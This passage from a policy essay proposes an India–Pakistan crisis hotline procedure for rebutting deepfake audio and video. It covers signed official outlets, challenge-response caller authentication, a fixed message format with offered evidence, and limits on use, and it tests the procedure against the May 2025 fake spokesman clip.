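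*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes much higher thresholds. To act on a recording, a commander would have to be at least 95 per cent sure of it for a strike in a populated area, 85 per cent for a strike in an uninhabited area, and 70 per cent for a reversible response without weapons. Those are reasonable rules for using force. But an alert is a precaution, and few generals would wait until they were 70 per cent sure before ordering one. A recording too doubtful to justify a strike could still prompt an alert, which can be the first step towards war.

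### Preparations in peacetime

The procedure would begin long before a crisis, with an exchange of lists on a fixed date, as India and Pakistan already do for their nuclear sites. Each government would name its official outlets, such as a military press office's website and video channel, and provide the public key used to check each outlet's signatures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, shows how signing genuine recordings can make unsigned ones less trustworthy, even when they pass a detector. In its example, 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass, so a recording that passes is 96 per cent likely to be genuine. If 90 per cent of the genuine recordings are signed, only about 67 unsigned genuine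 ones pass, along with the same 30 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes is only 69 per cent likely to be genuine.

The officer checking a clip should look for the signed original on the listed outlet rather than test the copy he has. In Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva's tests, the signature check worked on nearly every untouched file and on none that had gone through ordinary recompression and cropping. They also warn that a computer with an old list of valid keys will keep accepting a stolen key after its owner has cancelled it. They recommend refreshing the list at least every 24 hours, but that is too slow in a crisis, so a government whose key was stolen would have to report it over the hotline at once.

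Each government would also list the statements it never makes by video. Pakistan might include changes in nuclear alert, threats to use nuclear weapons and offers to surrender, and promise to issue all of these as signed text. A government could break this promise, but it would have a reason not to. Its rival would dismiss a genuine threat made by video as a fake, and governments that make nuclear threats want the other side to believe them. The list wouldn't help with a leaked order, which nobody meant to publish.

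Finally, experts from both sides would test forensic tools together, on the model of the Joint Verification Experiment. They should agree to report how much a result changes the odds that a recording is fake, rather than a verdict. India and Pakistan could accept that number while disagreeing about how likely a fake was before the test, and neither would have to concede the whole argument. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) extends the caution about detectors with shared training data to signed records, and counts several records from one authority as one source. By that rule, India should treat a denial signed by both Pakistan's army and its foreign office as coming from one source.

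### The message itself

When a dangerous clip appears, the accused government sends a message in a form that both sides approved in peacetime. It has four parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The file | Audio, 41 seconds, in Urdu; where the earliest known copy is; the disputed sentence, word for word |
| The denial | One box for "the recording is false" and a separate box for "no such order exists" |
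| The evidence | "Launchers at any three garrisons you choose will stand in the open from 09:00 to 10:00" |
| The question | "Do you accept this? If not, what else do you need to see?" |

The file's digital fingerprint alone would be a poor way to identify it, because the fingerprint changes each time an app recompresses the clip. The denial has two boxes because a government may know that a recording is false before it knows what its own forces have done, as India did with the stray drone in May 2025. The question gives the receiving officer something definite to answer. The two sides would agree in advance on a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, for at least an acknowledgement.

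The duty officer could send a holding message on his own authority, saying that his side has seen the clip and is checking it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that bilateral hotlines depend heavily on leaders delegating authority beforehand. India's two days of silence after its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022 are a good argument for delegating at least this much. The denial would need confirmation from the officer in the clip and, if the clip shows a nuclear order, from whoever controls the weapons.

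Before the two officers discuss anything, each would check the other by challenge and response. The Indian officer reads out a random number. The Pakistani officer types it into a device that holds a secret key and reads back the code that the device calculates from the number and the key. The Indian officer's device, which holds the same key, should show the same code. Then they swap roles. A cloned voice would not help an impostor who lacked the device, and a recording of an earlier call would be useless because the number changes every time. This check would work on the ordinary telephone line that the DGMOs have.

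The rules for evidence are the hardest part of the procedure to design. A government can expose a doctored public video by releasing the original footage, which it could not do if the video were genuine. A cloned voice has no original recording to release, so the accused government has to offer evidence about its forces. That may suit the rival better anyway, since India most needs to know whether the launchers have moved.

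Letting the rival choose what to inspect makes cheating harder. Suppose Pakistan keeps launchers at ten garrisons and has secretly emptied five. If India picks one at random, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the launchers in place. If it picks three, the chance that all three are full is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8 per cent. With that figure in place of the 5 per cent in the earlier example, finding three full garrisons would lower the Indian official's estimate from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. A smaller dispersal is much harder to catch. If Pakistan had emptied only two of the ten garrisons, it would pass the check 47 per cent of the time, and the official's estimate would fall only to 20 per cent. Pakistan could also cheat by using dummy launchers.

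### The yearly review

Once a year, officers from both sides would review the messages they had exchanged, as the American and Soviet navies did with incidents at sea. They would replace old keys, retest the forensic tools against new generators and correct any denial that had proved wrong.

The review would also give both governments a reason to be honest. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites Joel Sobel's 1985 result that a sender who expects to deal with the same listener again may communicate more honestly to build credibility. This is probably true of routine cases, but it is much less reassuring about the most important one, because a government that planned to lie once, on the eve of a war, would also want a spotless record beforehand.

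### Where the parts come from

Very little of this procedure is new. In the table, "inference" marks parts based on reasoning from the cases rather than on an agreement or a published plan.

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Exchange of lists on a fixed date | Existing agreement (India–Pakistan, 1988, for nuclear sites) |
| Signed official outlets | Published proposal (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva) |
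| Handing the signing keys to a rival | Inference |
| List of statements never made by video | Inference |
| Joint standards for forensic tools | Published proposal (Mirza, in Modern Diplomacy); the blind test is an inference from the 1988 nuclear experiment |
| Message in a fixed form | Existing agreements (US–Soviet, 1987; India–Pakistan, 2005) |
| Right to ask a question | Existing agreements (US–Soviet, 1971; India–Pakistan, 2007) |
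| Time limit for an answer | Inference |
| Evidence sent with the denial | Inference |
| Authentication of the caller | Published proposal (Steins); the 1963 hotline's tapes did a similar job |
| Yearly review | Existing agreement (US–Soviet, 1972) |

The procedure borrows mostly methods for sending a message. Its suggestions for making the rival believe that message are inferences, and nobody has tried them between nuclear powers.

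### The spokesman's clip on a clock

The fake admission attributed to Pakistan's military spokesman in May 2025 is the best case for testing the procedure, because fact-checkers recorded when they published. The times in the left-hand column are approximate because the hour of the first post is unknown, and the right-hand column contains estimates.

| Time after the first post | What happened | What the procedure might have added |
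|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clip appears on X on 8 May | |
| Within a few hours | An X account calls it altered; The Express Tribune reports that the spokesman said no such thing; Indian outlets run it as true | Pakistan's press office sees the clip and sends a holding message |
| About 20 minutes after that | | The spokesman confirms that he never said it; the denial goes out, noting that the clip is unsigned and on no listed outlet |
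| About 30 minutes later | | India acknowledges the message, having checked the listed outlets |
| An hour or two later | | Pakistan sends the original footage from December 2024 |
| At least 13 hours | Chatterjee publishes the match with the December footage | |

The procedure could have given Indian officials a denial with supporting evidence perhaps ten hours before the first detailed fact-check. The estimates for the call are fairly safe, since a hotline message in 1967 took eight minutes to reach President Johnson from Soviet operators, even with translation. The spokesman was easy to find because he gave a second news conference that day. His office could also have found the original recording quickly because, as Alt News discovered, it was on the office's own YouTube channel.

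Noticing the clip would have taken longer than any other step. Mirza reported in Modern Diplomacy that Pakistan's official crisis communication procedures included no way to detect deepfakes quickly. If the press office had first heard of the clip from the next day's newspapers, even a perfect hotline would have saved almost no time. Waiting for the DGMOs' regular call would have been worse, because the next one was due on Tuesday 13 May, three days after the ceasefire.

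The private message on the hotline would not have reached the public, either. Sagar and Mahajan (2025) report in *The Digital Frontier* that users on X shared the clip nearly 700,000 times before the investigative group Bellingcat exposed it, though that number may be a count of views. A signed public rebuttal would have had to go out at the same time as the private message, and Indian editors would have needed a reason to look at it.

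It is also unclear whether Pakistan should have used the channel for this clip, which is useful here as a test of speed. A false admission that two jets were lost might have made India bolder, but it did not signal a coming attack, and the fake spokesman even urged dialogue.

A faked audio order to raise a nuclear alert would take much longer to resolve. It might spread privately for hours before Pakistan heard of it, though Pakistan could still issue a denial soon after that. No original footage would exist, and launchers in the open would be useful evidence only when an Indian satellite or aircraft could see them, which might not be until the next morning. A live video link from the garrison would be quicker, but India would have to ask whether that was synthetic too. So for several hours India would have only the denial, which leaves its official at 26 per cent. The exception is if India's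 own sensors already have the launchers in view, as Soviet ships had the American carriers in view in 1967. Pakistan would then only have to tell India where to look.

### If the recording is genuine

A government that has raised its alert can use the procedure to lie, by claiming that a genuine recording is fabricated. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials at the International Criminal Court, points out that a commander who calls a genuine recording a clone can gain without convincing anyone. He may delay the case or force the other side into costly arguments between experts. In a nuclear crisis, a government can benefit from the delay itself, because three hours spent exchanging polite messages give its launchers time to leave their garrisons.

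The reply is to make sure that a denial alone gains a government nothing. The receiving government should promise to answer within the time limit, but should not promise to hold its forces still while it waits. If it asks for evidence and gets none, it is entitled to become more suspicious, as in the example, where the official's estimate rises to 67 per cent. This is a decent reply, but an innocent government that cannot prove its innocence in time suffers because guilty ones exist, and its rival, still free to raise its alert, may well do so.

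### If the rival likes the fake

In May 2025 some Indian social media users wanted false stories to spread. Khan and colleagues quote one with more than 460,000 followers: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." A government might privately take the same view. It could accept a denial over the hotline but leave the clip online because it raised morale or made an attack easier to justify.

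India has the power to act quickly. Since February 2026, large platforms there have had three hours to comply with a government or court order about content, down from 36, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. But India would not accept a hotline agreement that obliged it to remove clips at Pakistan's request, and Pakistan would hardly accept the reverse.

A weaker remedy would let the accused government publish its message if the rival had not replied within, say, six hours. Leaders who later cited the clip could not claim that nobody had told them. Publication might embarrass a government that cares what Washington or its own newspapers think, but it would also end the privacy that makes a quiet correction possible, so governments would have to use it rarely. The procedure offers no remedy against a government that is looking for a pretext.

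### If complaints flood the channel

Uzair Rizvi, the Delhi fact-checker, told the Reuters Institute that a month's worth of misinformation hit social media within a few hours. He examined about 70 false posts on the first day of the fighting. Handling them at ten minutes each would have taken one duty officer almost 12 hours. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that one false claim about the destruction of Karachi's port had two million views within a week and no correction attached. With this much false material online, a government would always have something to dispute.

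A strict threshold would remove most of this. The channel would accept only recordings or documents that seem to show an attack, a nuclear alert, an order to begin either, or a nuclear accident. It would accept the forged radiation letter but not a deepfake that BOOM exposed in November 2025, of India's air chief criticising the purchase of Indian-made jets after a fatal crash.

Governments will still be tempted to send messages about clips that fall below the threshold, so a limit on the number of messages, perhaps three a day, would help. Following Fearon's argument about costly signals, the limit would also make each message a little more credible, because a government that uses one on a trivial clip has fewer left for a dangerous one. A third party could use up the allowance by releasing a dozen alarming fakes, so one message would have to cover any number of related clips, and a message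 about a clip of a nuclear order should never count towards the limit.

### If the proof is a secret

Some of the best evidence about a recording would reveal how a government gathers intelligence. India, for example, might have a clean copy of an intercepted order. Pakistan might be able to show that the commander supposedly recorded was somewhere else at the time, but only by disclosing his movements.

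The two governments can withhold some of this information. India can test its own copy with the agreed software and report only the result, but it could lie, and Pakistan could not check the result without the file. India can also ask about the words in the recording without producing a copy or naming a source. Pakistan would still guess that India had been listening and might stop using the line. India would have to decide whether the answer was worth losing that source, and intelligence agencies tend to resist such trades.

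Offering evidence about launchers avoids this problem but creates a worse one. Fearon notes that states conceal their capabilities when revealing them would leave them vulnerable or spoil a first strike, and a launcher standing in the open at a known hour is an easy target. If Pakistani officers share Lewis's view that India may feel compelled to strike first, they will see an Indian request to look at three garrisons as a request for three targets. Choosing a few sites at random would limit the damage to those sites. Pakistan could also insist that India not look at the rest, though it can't stop a satellite from doing so. Beyond these measures, there is no good answer to the problem. The evidence most likely to calm India is the evidence Pakistan would be most afraid to give, especially in the kind of crisis the procedure was designed for.
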